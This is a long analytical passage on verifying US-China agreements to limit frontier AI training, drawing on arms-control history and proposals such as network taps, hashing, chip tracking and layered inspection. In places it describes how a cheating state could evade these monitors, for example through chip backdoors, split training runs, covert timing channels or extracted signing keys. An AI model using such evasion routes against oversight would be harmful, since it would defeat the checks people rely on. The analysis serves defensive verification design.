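Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, add the cost of cheating and the chance that it works. In each period, a state can pay *k* to arm in secret, with a chance λ of success and a chance τ that its rival notices if it fails. If it succeeds, the rival sees the new weapon anyway. Let S be what the two sides save by having a deal, and G what success is worth to the cheater compared with getting caught. Leaving out their discount on future gains, the deal holds if

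[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − *k*

When S is 10, G is 50 and *k* is 1, the rival needs a 33 per cent chance of noticing a secret programme that has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period. If the chance of success doubles to 20 per cent, the rival needs an 88 per cent chance of noticing the programme. A weapon that a state can build quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring than a slow one, as does a weapon that would greatly shift the balance of power. People who expect superintelligence soon think it would have both properties.

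### How long a violation takes

Nitze's standard also requires detection in time to respond. Suppose both states freeze their frontier AI and the follower, which is 4 months behind, starts a hidden project. Because the project has fewer chips and must stay secret, it advances at half the normal speed and reaches the frozen frontier after 8 months. In general, a project that starts *L* months behind and runs at a fraction *v* of normal speed reaches the frozen frontier after *L*/*v* months.

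The Verifier needs some of the 8 months to respond. If its government takes two months to confirm the evidence and agree on a response, and three more to restart its own programme, it has only the first three months to detect the project. To have a 40 per cent chance of finding the project in that time, the Verifier needs a 16 per cent chance each month. The table keeps the response time at five months and varies the other assumptions.

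| Starting gap in months | Speed of hidden project | Months to draw level | Months left for detection | Monthly chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Half | 18 | 13 | 4% |
| 4 | A quarter | 16 | 11 | 5% |
| 4 | Half | 8 | 3 | 16% |
| 2 | Half | 4 | None | Not achievable |

Published estimates of China's lag range from about four months to possibly nine, so they lead to very different inspection systems. If a follower stole the leader's model, it would start with no gap, and the Verifier would have no time to respond.

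Early detection still doesn't restore the leader's position. If the Verifier finds the project after one month, its government restarts work in month six, with only one month of its four-month lead left. But a violator reaches breakout only when it has an advantage that others can't undo in time, so drawing level isn't enough. If breakout required a three-month lead, the hidden project would need 14 months to reach it, which leaves nine months for detection.

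Detection times based on these calculations protect only the state that is ahead. A leader that cheats has no gap to close, and every month of secret work extends its lead. If it started four months ahead and ran a secret project at half speed, it would be eight months ahead after eight months. Beijing would therefore have reason to ask for faster detection than Washington needs.

Five months is also an optimistic guess at how long a response takes. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), American officials became aware after 2010 that Russia was violating the INF Treaty. The Trump administration was still reviewing how to respond in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The United States did not withdraw until August 2019. Governments might move faster if they thought a violation could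 decide an AI race, but they would also be less sure what they had found.

The speed of a hidden project depends partly on how many chips it has, though nobody knows how much. If speed is proportional to the number of chips, a project with a tenth of the usual number needs 40 months to close a 4-month gap. If speed is proportional to the square root of that number, the project needs about 13 months.

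Better algorithms let a project get the same result from fewer chips. Harack and colleagues assume that algorithms could improve rapidly. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper they cite by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a likely range of 5 to 14. A hidden cluster with an eighth of the compute that today's frontier model required could start training an equally capable model only after three halvings. That would take 15 months at the fastest rate, 24 at the central estimate and 42 at the slowest, plus training time.

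The same trend makes inspection harder each year. If the smallest hidden cluster that mattered was 10,000 chips when two states signed an agreement, that threshold would fall to 1,250 two years later at the central estimate. A fixed cap on compute would also allow steadily better models, so an agreement meant to stop capability from growing would have to lower the cap over time or restrict research on algorithms, which is much harder to monitor.

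### The trade-off between transparency and security

A state could speed up detection by letting in more inspectors, but inspectors learn more than whether the state is complying. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the Verifier can use this extra information to attack or to arm more effectively. They show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, even with imperfect monitoring and however great the temptation to cheat. An agreement therefore has to be transparent enough to deter the Prover from cheating, but not so transparent that the Verifier would rather break it and use what it has learned.

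With the scores used above, monitoring at declared sites is the only one of three options that works. It might give a 50 per cent chance of detecting cheating, above the 40 per cent needed to deter it, and the Prover would lose 1 point from disclosed secrets. Satellites alone would disclose no secrets but might give only a 20 per cent chance. Unlimited access might give a 90 per cent chance, but the Prover would refuse because it would lose 4 points, and mutual restraint is worth only 3 points more than a mutual race. If monitoring at declared sites also took 4 points from the Prover, because the data centres did military work, no agreement would be possible.

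Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking evidence. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors until the 2003 war. The office that hid the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to enter the palaces where he lived. The United States was supporting efforts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the latest inspection request would endanger the regime. American officials mostly saw the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons.

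Britain made a similar calculation between the world wars, though its leaders had less at stake personally. Its Admiralty feared that inspections would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which would have given France reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. France would not accept limits on armies and air forces without inspections, and the great powers never agreed on any.

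A sceptic could reply that the Iraqi case doesn't show that more access would have worked. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that inspectors could not have proved that Iraq had no programme. Coe and Vaynman answer that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, did prove it, at modest cost. But by then American forces had overthrown Saddam, so the search shows what inspectors can establish when they don't need a government's consent. Before the war, Washington might have found reason to doubt even a very thorough inspection.

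Domestic politics may also help explain why arms control is rare. Earlier scholars thought it was the main obstacle, and a 2026 book by Vaynman herself gives it a larger role. She argues that uncertainty caused by political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can push rivals towards an agreement and influence how much monitoring they choose. The trade-off may therefore be more useful for identifying which agreements are possible than for predicting when governments will sign one. The three cases cover almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries, but the trade-off didn't necessarily cause all the arming in those cases.

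For AI, the trade-off between verification and secrecy depends on what else the inspected data centre is used for. Harack and colleagues point out that letting inspectors check every chip's location would greatly help a treaty, but a military would then worry about an enemy attacking those locations. A data centre used for online shopping has fewer secrets than one used to plan air strikes, but many companies could do both on the same machines. If a rival's spies have already learned everything an inspection would reveal, the inspection would not reduce secrecy any further, though few governments would admit that their secrets had been stolen.

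Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate could ease the trade-off by reporting only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations and keep out spies, and Beijing might find that difficult after the CIA used inspections in Iraq for spying. This is one reason Harack prefers cryptographic checks. Both sides can read the code in advance, and unlike a human inspector, it keeps only the information it was designed to record.

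### Technologies with civilian and military uses

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines which technologies make the trade-off between verification and secrecy worst. It classifies 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. A Verifier needs closer inspection when the two uses look alike, and each inspection exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

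| | Used for a few purposes | Used widely |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles after 1970 | Limited inspection, or none: warships, tanks |
| **Military and civilian use look alike** | Intrusive inspection is acceptable: nuclear material | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970 |

Nuclear power stations show why the second column matters. The plants that make reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb, so satellites aren't enough to verify how a plant is being used. But an inspector in a nuclear plant learns little about tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in the 1960s that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, yet they also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

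Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it, and the Soviet Union wanted any ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. Verifying a ban would have required inspections, but by the 1980s satellites supported so much military and commercial activity that the United States considered inspections too revealing.

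Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the American-Soviet missile limits of the 1970s, after talks on a freeze had failed in 1964. Vaynman and Volpe add that military missiles had also become easier to tell apart from civilian rockets. In the early 1960s, both used the same boosters and launch sites in the Soviet Union. By the 1970s, military missiles sat in underground silos, while civilian rockets had grown larger and used separate launch facilities. Better satellites would have been less useful if the two had still looked alike.

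Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone and doubt that states can control its military uses. They think states might do better to limit the uses of AI that others can observe, even though others would then learn of a violation only after the damage. Their pessimism seems justified for a rule against AI that chooses military targets, because the same model might sort photographs for a newspaper and for an air force.

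The argument is less convincing for a cap on the largest training runs. The cap would apply to military and civilian models alike, so inspectors wouldn't need to know a model's purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar idea from the 1920s and 1930s, when states could have limited mechanised armies by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles. Verification would have been much easier, but countries would have had to do without cars and lorries. They would give up less under a cap on frontier training, though they would still lose whatever good the next generation of models would do.

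Vaynman and Volpe's data isn't enough to determine how controllable AI is. Their list covers weapons and the vehicles that carry them, but leaves out components such as microprocessors and technologies that only improve other weapons. They therefore extrapolate their conclusion about AI from drones and satellites.

### Proving that there is no secret project

A Prover can show an inspector a declared data centre, its chips and its records, but it can't show in the same way that it has no undeclared data centres. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof, because showing that something exists takes one example, while ruling it out means searching everywhere it might be.

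A search that finds nothing is still some evidence that there is nothing to find. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China has a secret project, and a search would find such a project half the time. If the search finds nothing, the estimate should fall to 11 per cent. If the search would find a project 90 per cent of the time, the estimate should fall to about 2 per cent, and only a perfect search would bring it to zero.

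This calculation fails if officials treat a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment. American intelligence agencies did this with Iraq in 1997, 1999 and 2002. Because Iraq had hidden weapons programmes successfully before, the agencies weren't surprised to find little direct evidence of a current one, and they kept presuming that it existed. An inspected state has little to gain from admitting more inspectors if the other side will interpret every inspection that finds nothing this way.

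Declarations make verification easier because once a state has listed its sites, any undeclared site is itself a violation, even if inspectors never learn what it was computing. Inspectors can also compare the list with electricity records and chip sales to look for missing sites.

Compute has a further advantage because the number of chips is finite, so a hidden project can't use chips that inspectors have accounted for. But inspectors need a good estimate of the total to know how many chips are missing. If they verified the equivalent of 500,000 H100s at declared Chinese sites, the earlier range of 130,000 to 900,000 would leave between none and 400,000 unaccounted for. Better records of chip production and smuggling would reduce that uncertainty more than another visit to a known data centre. Secret chip factories would make the count unreliable, although Harack and colleagues note that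 a country with most of its engineers and money in known factories has less left for hidden ones.

### Warships, missiles and germs

The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 limited the size, guns and total tonnage of large warships but did not provide for inspections. Spies and newspapers could follow a battleship through its years of construction. They couldn't detect a small excess in tonnage, but the British Admiralty thought that only a large excess would matter, which is close to Nitze's later standard. The treaties restrained naval spending until the mid-1930s, when Japan abandoned them for political reasons that better verification would not have changed.

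Large data centres share some of these features. They take a long time to build and need a lot of power, so a limit on new sites above a certain size might need few inspectors. But a training run is harder to verify than a battleship, because its purpose isn't visible from the outside and it can be split among many small sites.

The INF Treaty banned smaller objects, American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many were on mobile launchers that could move at night and escape satellites. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms, and the final treaty gave inspectors more limited access. At a Soviet missile factory, a sensor checked whether each departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2007)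 describes the 13-year inspection system as one of "unparalleled intrusiveness".

Inspectors confirmed that the Soviet Union had destroyed all 1,846 missiles it had declared. But it had also supplied 72 SS-23 missiles to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria without declaring them, and the United States learned of them only in 1990, when East Germany said it was destroying its own. American negotiators had avoided asking about missiles held by allies, partly because West Germany had some American missiles. The undeclared missiles amounted to about 4 per cent of the declared total and didn't threaten the treaty's purpose.

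An AI agreement could have the same gap if it covered only chips on American and Chinese soil, since Chinese companies also rent computing time elsewhere in Asia. The factory sensor is a more encouraging precedent, because an AI monitor would also have to reveal only one fact about a computation. Monitoring AI would be harder, though, because any INF missile that an inspector found after the elimination period was a violation, while the chips used for a forbidden training run would be legal when used for something else.

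The INF Treaty also became less secure over time. Its inspections ended in 2001, years before Russia's violation came to light. Anderson and Nelson (2019) argue that the treaty suited the late Cold War so closely that it couldn't adapt to later changes. AI hardware and training methods change much faster than missiles do, so inspectors would need authority to update their methods without a new treaty each time.

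The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no system for verifying compliance. Effective inspections would have had to examine ordinary biotechnology companies and might have exposed their trade secrets. Harack and colleagues add that the great powers thought a secret violation was unlikely to seriously threaten their security. Richard Nixon reportedly said that if anyone used germs against the United States, it would respond with nuclear weapons.

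The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme, partly inside an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected a violation but learned its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

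As with biological weapons, forbidden AI work can look just like useful civilian work, and an existing model, like a sample of bacteria, is easy to hide and copy. An AI agreement without inspections could therefore fail in the same way, with the first good evidence coming from a defector years too late. But a large AI training project needs tens of thousands of advanced chips, which are scarcer than anything a germ laboratory needs, so inspectors have a better chance of finding it than they had of finding Biopreparat's laboratories.

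Missing a violation of an AI agreement could also do more harm than missing a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States could tolerate a weak ban on biological weapons because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. If a secret AI system could defeat that deterrent, as some advocates of racing believe, an AI agreement would need much stronger verification than the convention has. A government that expects AI mainly to make its rival richer could accept a larger risk of missing a violation.

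## What can be verified today and what would take years

An inspector in a data centre today could count its chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras, but would have no reliable way to find out what the chips had computed. Whether anyone can verify an agreement therefore depends heavily on what it restricts. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could already verify some AI agreements, but that verifying rules about the computations in data centres would first require about five years of serious work.

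### Planning for a difficult case

Harack and colleagues deliberately chose difficult assumptions. They assumed that developers can spread a training run over many sites with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may quickly increase what a given number of chips can do. They also assumed that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty may have to cover. A monitoring system that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones.

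| Assumption | What the monitoring system must do | What becomes easier if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can split training between sites | Cover small data centres as well as large ones | Inspectors can concentrate on the largest sites |
| Algorithms improve quickly | Cover smaller clusters every year | A fixed limit on compute stays useful for longer |
| Armed forces and spies use AI | Keep models and data hidden from the Verifier | Inspectors can read code and records directly |
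| Treaties cover sensitive uses | Work inside secret data centres | States can exempt military sites |

The first assumption greatly increases the number of sites to inspect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that sites with as few as 5,000 chips might jointly carry out a large training run. A run that needed 100,000 chips could then be split across 20 sites, none of which would stand out by itself.

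The fourth assumption is a political choice. A treaty that exempted military data centres would be easier to sign, but a state could then move forbidden training into an exempt site. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI facilities away from other secret equipment, so that inspectors see fewer secrets. They also want research on data centres in shipping containers, which an army could move to undisclosed locations while keeping them under monitoring.

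Under these assumptions, they rated several kinds of agreement:

| Kind of agreement | Example | Verifiable today | Verifiable after five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share what is known about AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
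| Pool resources | Fund a joint project | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to a dangerous computation | No | Maybe |
| Regulate data centres | Limit what they may compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Restrict what a drone may do | Very limited | Limited |

States can verify a pooled project because the joint body tells its members enough to show that nobody is misusing their contributions. But a state that receives chips or knowledge can hardly prove that it will never use them against the supplier, and better technology would help only slightly. Weapons remain hard to verify because inspectors cannot follow a drone on a secret mission the way they can monitor a data centre, and few armies would let a rival study the software that guides it.

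The ratings are expert judgments, and not every author agreed with every claim in the report. The five years begin only when governments make a serious effort, so the date gets later the longer they wait.

### Checking a computation without reading it

Suppose a treaty lets China use a certain data centre to run an approved model for customers but bans training there. Beijing wants to prove that it is complying without showing anyone the model or the customers' questions. Harack and colleagues outline how it might do this, and Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, provide a detailed design for part of the equipment. A check along these lines would have five steps:

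1. Engineers from both countries inspect the data centre's hardware and then keep it under continuous monitoring. They make sure that every cable to the outside world passes through a network tap, a device that copies the traffic.
2. The tap turns the traffic into hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the data behind it. The American side receives only the hashes, and the Chinese side stores the data. Each hash is a cryptographic commitment, because Beijing can't later present different data without producing a mismatch.
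3. Some time later, the American side picks hashes at random. The Chinese side sends the matching data and the model to a neutral data centre, which both countries have built and inspected and where neither can read the other's data.
4. Computers at the neutral data centre confirm that the data matches the hashes. They then run the approved model on the recorded questions and compare its answers with the recorded ones. The American side can add secret tests of its own.
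5. The neutral data centre reports only whether the records passed.

The American side can check a random sample of the records instead of all of them. If a share *p* of the records is false and it checks *k* records, its chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of catching a Prover that falsified 0.1 per cent of its records. The chance would fall to 27 per cent if the Prover falsified only 0.01 per cent.

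Neither government would trust a tap that contained the other's processors. Cankaya and colleagues avoid this problem with optical splitters, simple components that divide a beam of light and run no software. The Chinese side can use one to check that the signal going to the American side contains the correct hashes and nothing else.

A data centre could also send out hidden messages through the timing of its traffic, or in the parts of each data packet that hold routine numbers instead of content. The proposed device would therefore change the timing and replace the routine numbers with random ones. Either side could hide a message in numbers it chose itself, so the two would generate them together with a coin-flip protocol, whose result neither can control.

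Even a perfect version of this device would leave large gaps, as Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge. Taps at the edge of a data centre would stop its operator from sending out a secretly trained model over the network, but not from training one. Somebody could still carry the model out on a disk, so the system also needs guards and cameras. Cankaya and colleagues leave the problem of re-running the model to other researchers. That step is difficult because the same model can give slightly different answers to the same question, and a cheater could hide information in the differences the Verifier had to tolerate.

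The neutral data centre is further from completion than the tap. Harack and colleagues still list working out a realistic plan for building one as a research topic. It would hold some of the most valuable secrets of two rival states, so both countries' hackers would have good reason to attack it.

### Equipment on the chip and beside it

Another version of the check uses confidential computing, a security feature that some leading AI chips already have. It shields data while the chip processes it and lets the chip issue a signed statement of which program it ran. A state with suitable chips could start using it fairly quickly. But the signature depends on a secret key inside the hardware, and the owner of a data centre has every opportunity to take the hardware apart.

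In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix demonstrated an attack of this kind, called TEE.fail. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory and extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD processors. With the keys, they could also make a workload appear to be protected by Nvidia's confidential computing when it wasn't. The attack requires access to the inside of the server, so seals and cameras might prevent it, but a Verifier couldn't rely on the chip alone.

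Manufacturers could also add new features for verification. One proposal would give each chip a usage allowance that shrinks as it computes. When the allowance runs out, the chip would stop working until somebody renewed its licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a version with 10,000 small security blocks on each chip. At up to 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use about 0.5 per cent of the transistors on an H100, so space is not the obstacle. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an owner might be able to access them through the chip's software.

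Ansari rated 20 hardware methods by reading the published research and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least developed. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure on-chip features, and that the new chips would take another 4 years to spread. If the companies started at the end of 2026, the features would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. By then more countries may be able to make advanced chips, in which case the cooperation of a few companies would no longer be enough.

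A rival would also have to believe that the new features contained no hidden functions. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Inspectors could destroy a random sample, but that wouldn't show that the remaining chips were the same.

Equipment outside the chip avoids several of these difficulties. Engineers can make it with older manufacturing methods that are easier to inspect, and two rival states could produce it together. Cankaya argues in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps can be added to any existing AI data centre. Harack and colleagues think focused work might produce and install off-chip equipment in as little as several months. But they say the cost and time of installing network equipment at scale are still unknown, so the estimate is best read as a possible minimum.

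Simple measurements of power use and network traffic are already useful when a data centre's owner cooperates. Ansari reports that software using them has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. Even so, it may flag many permitted jobs. If 10 of 1,000 jobs were forbidden training runs and the software misclassified 5 per cent of both forbidden and permitted jobs, it would flag about 59 jobs, about 50 of them permitted. Nobody has systematically tested the software against an owner who disguises training as something else.

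### Six layers and the ways they could fail together

Baker and colleagues propose using six layers of verification at once, since any one might fail. Each layer, if fully developed, is supposed to verify compliance by itself. The last two columns of the table give examples of how a cheater might evade one layer and what might still reveal the cheating.

| Layer | What the Verifier learns from | How a cheater might get past it | What might still expose the cheater |
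|---|---|---|---|
| Security features on chips | Records kept by the chips | Use chips with a hidden backdoor | Traffic between the chips |
| Network taps | Data that chips exchange | Disguise training as permitted work | An unusual pattern of power use |
| Analog sensors | Measurements such as power use | Overstate the computing that permitted work needed | A re-run of that work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | Employ a few loyal people | Any of the technical layers |
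| Interviews | Contradictions between staff | Coach them to lie | The chips' records |
| National intelligence | Spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Improve security | A whistleblower |

A chip maker could build in a backdoor that makes its chips log a forbidden training run as ordinary work for customers. The chips would still have to exchange the data that training requires, and a tap inside the data centre would record that exchange. An engineer who helped install the backdoor might also report it.

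If each of the six layers missed a violation 60 per cent of the time and they failed independently, all six would miss it only 5 per cent of the time. But Baker and colleagues call them only "largely independent". The taps and the sensors both depend on a trusted cluster to analyse their data, so a spy who corrupted that cluster could defeat both. A government that staffed a secret project with a few loyal people would weaken the whistleblower programme, the interviews and the work of foreign spies. If the six layers amounted to three independent ones, all of them would miss a violation 22 per cent of the time.

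More layers also mean more false alarms. If each layer raised a false alarm about an honest state once in 50 years, six independent layers would produce at least one in about 11 per cent of years. Governments would need to agree on how to investigate an alarm from one layer when the other five showed nothing wrong.

The scheme is mostly a plan. Baker and colleagues based their working paper on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and it had not been formally peer reviewed. They found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but expect that a determined state could get past the on-chip and off-chip layers until engineers make substantial progress. Until then, a Verifier would depend mainly on the three layers that use people, and Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective those layers would be.

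### Using inspectors where the technology is missing

Scher and Thiergart give governments more reason to think they could act soon. They agree that most methods need years of research, but argue that physical access to data centres can often make up for missing technology. Both worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence and so has an interest in showing that states could verify a halt. Their argument is stronger for locating chips than for determining what the chips are used for.

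Inspectors could locate chips by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. MIRI's own *Summary* of the report says states could do this almost immediately. A less intrusive method would have each chip answer signals from several servers around the world. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a chip that replied within 10 milliseconds would have to be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. US officials could tell that a chip was in eastern China without learning which building it was in. But an owner who extracted the chip's secret key could have another computer answer in its place.

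Inspectors can also confirm that chips are switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, treat a complete shutdown as the last resort when monitoring leaves too much doubt. A treaty that closed the largest data centres would therefore be easier to verify than one that banned training but let them keep serving customers, although closing them would do far more damage to the economy.

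To check that working chips aren't training a large model, Scher and Thiergart suggest compute accounting. The Prover records what its chips do, the Verifier has part of the work repeated on trusted computers, and the two sides check that too little computing time is left unaccounted for to allow a violation. But small gaps can add up. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the records accounted for 95 per cent of them, 360,000 would be left over, and fifty such data centres would leave 18 million a month. Meta needed about 31 million H100-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, so a state that could combine the gaps would have enough for such a model in less than two months.

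Scher and Thiergart also see promise in limiting the connections between chips. In their example, 128 chips can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. They think engineers could set this up with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code.

A rough calculation shows why the limit might work. Suppose the 128 chips produce 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second for customers, and each token takes up 200 bytes with its packaging. The group then has to send 2 megabytes a second. To help train a model with a trillion parameters, it might have to share 2 terabytes of data with other groups after each step, which would take more than 11 days at that rate. But if a new training method cut the data by a factor of 1,000, each transfer would take only 17 minutes, and the limit would be much less useful.

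When the Verifier tests a rival's model, it has to be sure that this is the model the Prover actually uses. Confidential computing might eventually provide that assurance. But MIRI writes that in 2026 AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. An inspector with the right model could therefore still miss a dangerous ability.

The published estimates of how long each method would take are not all estimates of the same thing:

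| Method | What the estimate covers | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Starting inspections | Almost immediate | MIRI |
| Network tap at the edge of a data centre | Building a demonstration device | A few months for a small team | Cankaya and colleagues |
| Off-chip equipment in general | Design, production and installation | Possibly several months | Harack and colleagues |
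| A secure processor added to existing chips | Design and testing of one version | Less than two years | Scher and Thiergart |
| New features inside AI chips | Development and widespread use | 5.5 to 8 years | Ansari, citing earlier work |

Inspection is the quickest method of verification but also the most intrusive, so two governments in a hurry could start with inspectors and replace some of them with equipment as it became ready.

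### Looking for undeclared sites

None of this monitoring covers a data centre that the Verifier doesn't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this the part of an agreement most likely to fail as the amount of compute needed for a violation shrinks. They estimate what an outsider could observe at three sizes:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider could observe | Known data centres of at least this power |
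|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling towers beside a fairly small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | At most 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with no obvious cooling equipment | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Satellites and electricity records become much less useful for detecting clusters below 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 100 chips uses about as much power as a medium-sized business, and there are millions of those. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s, a threshold far below what a satellite could pick out.

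The figure of 10,000 comes from a single published analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But it applies only if nobody is trying to hide. If a state were trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. Epoch AI warns that it may miss sites below 100 megawatts, which suggests that an ordinary search is less thorough than the 10-megawatt figure implies.

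Inspectors would begin by looking for buildings with unusual cooling towers. As better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed for a violation, inspectors would soon have to look for sites that resemble ordinary buildings, such as hotels.

For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of relying on searches for buildings. This is feasible because the supply chain is narrow: it depends on ASML and TSMC, and only three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. If every new chip went into a monitored site, states would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

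Chinese factories are a weak point in this plan because Huawei can have chips made in China instead of by TSMC. American officials can track exports from Taiwan with the help of a friendly government, but tracking Huawei's production would require inspectors in Chinese factories. Beijing would probably demand the same access to American and Taiwanese factories.

Existing chips are hard to trace as well. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. That figure is a rough guess, but a million H100s would have about five times the capacity of the Google site in Nebraska. A state would still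 need to gather and power the chips and keep its staff quiet.

Staff are more likely to expose a large project than a small one. If each person who knew about a secret site had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, a site known to 200 people would have an 87 per cent chance of being exposed that year, and a site known to 20 would have an 18 per cent chance. People in a dictatorship may be far less willing to speak, as the long secrecy of the Soviet biological weapons programme suggests.

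### The first pilots

Engineers began testing parts of these systems in 2026. In May, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*. They discussed how an outsider could get trustworthy evidence about an AI system without unrestricted access to it. In July, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development.

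Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot records network traffic, re-runs some of the work, and compares the results using DiFR, a method that allows for small differences between honest runs of the same model. The pilot is unfinished, and Amodo's account reports no results.

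The start-up Lucid Computing is preparing a more adversarial test. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes adding monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100s each. The equipment will have to support three claims, including one about where the computing takes place. An independent, government-funded team will try to defeat it. Lucid Computing won't see the test plan in advance, and the results will be public even if the equipment fails. The company also offers researchers free space at a site in Sunnyvale, California, but its *ai infra field guide* lists only one installed cabinet there, with no promise of AI chips.

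These tests involved far fewer chips than a treaty would cover. Cankaya and colleagues want their device to work with 100,000 chips or more, over 6,000 times as many as the 16 in Lucid Computing's two servers. A system that worked on 16 chips might fail at that scale because of the volume of traffic, or because technicians constantly replace broken parts and each replacement is a chance to cheat.

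A demonstration device would be cheap by the AI industry's standards. Cankaya and colleagues think it would cost about as much as a few engineers' pay for several months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues urged the United States in August 2026 to speed up such work, even though they weren't sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm. Companies may have a commercial reason to help pay. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the US government could verify how foreign buyers used American chips, it might allow some sales it now bans.

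A successful test in Europe or California would not necessarily convince Beijing, which would want its own engineers to attack the equipment. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 24 November 2026) discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. Its authors are Chinese and Western, and include Lu Chuanying and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The paper describes some available methods as more mature than others, and calls for more testing and for talks between researchers, companies and public authorities.

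## Keeping a lead or threatening sabotage in place of verification

The United States could pursue either of two strategies without waiting for engineers to finish testing verification equipment. It could try to stay so far ahead of China that it could slow down without a Chinese promise to do the same, or it could threaten to sabotage any Chinese project that came close to superintelligence. The first strategy assumes that China can't catch up while the United States spends time on safety. The second assumes that American spies can find a dangerous project, and that China would rather give it up than fight.

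### The case for a bigger lead

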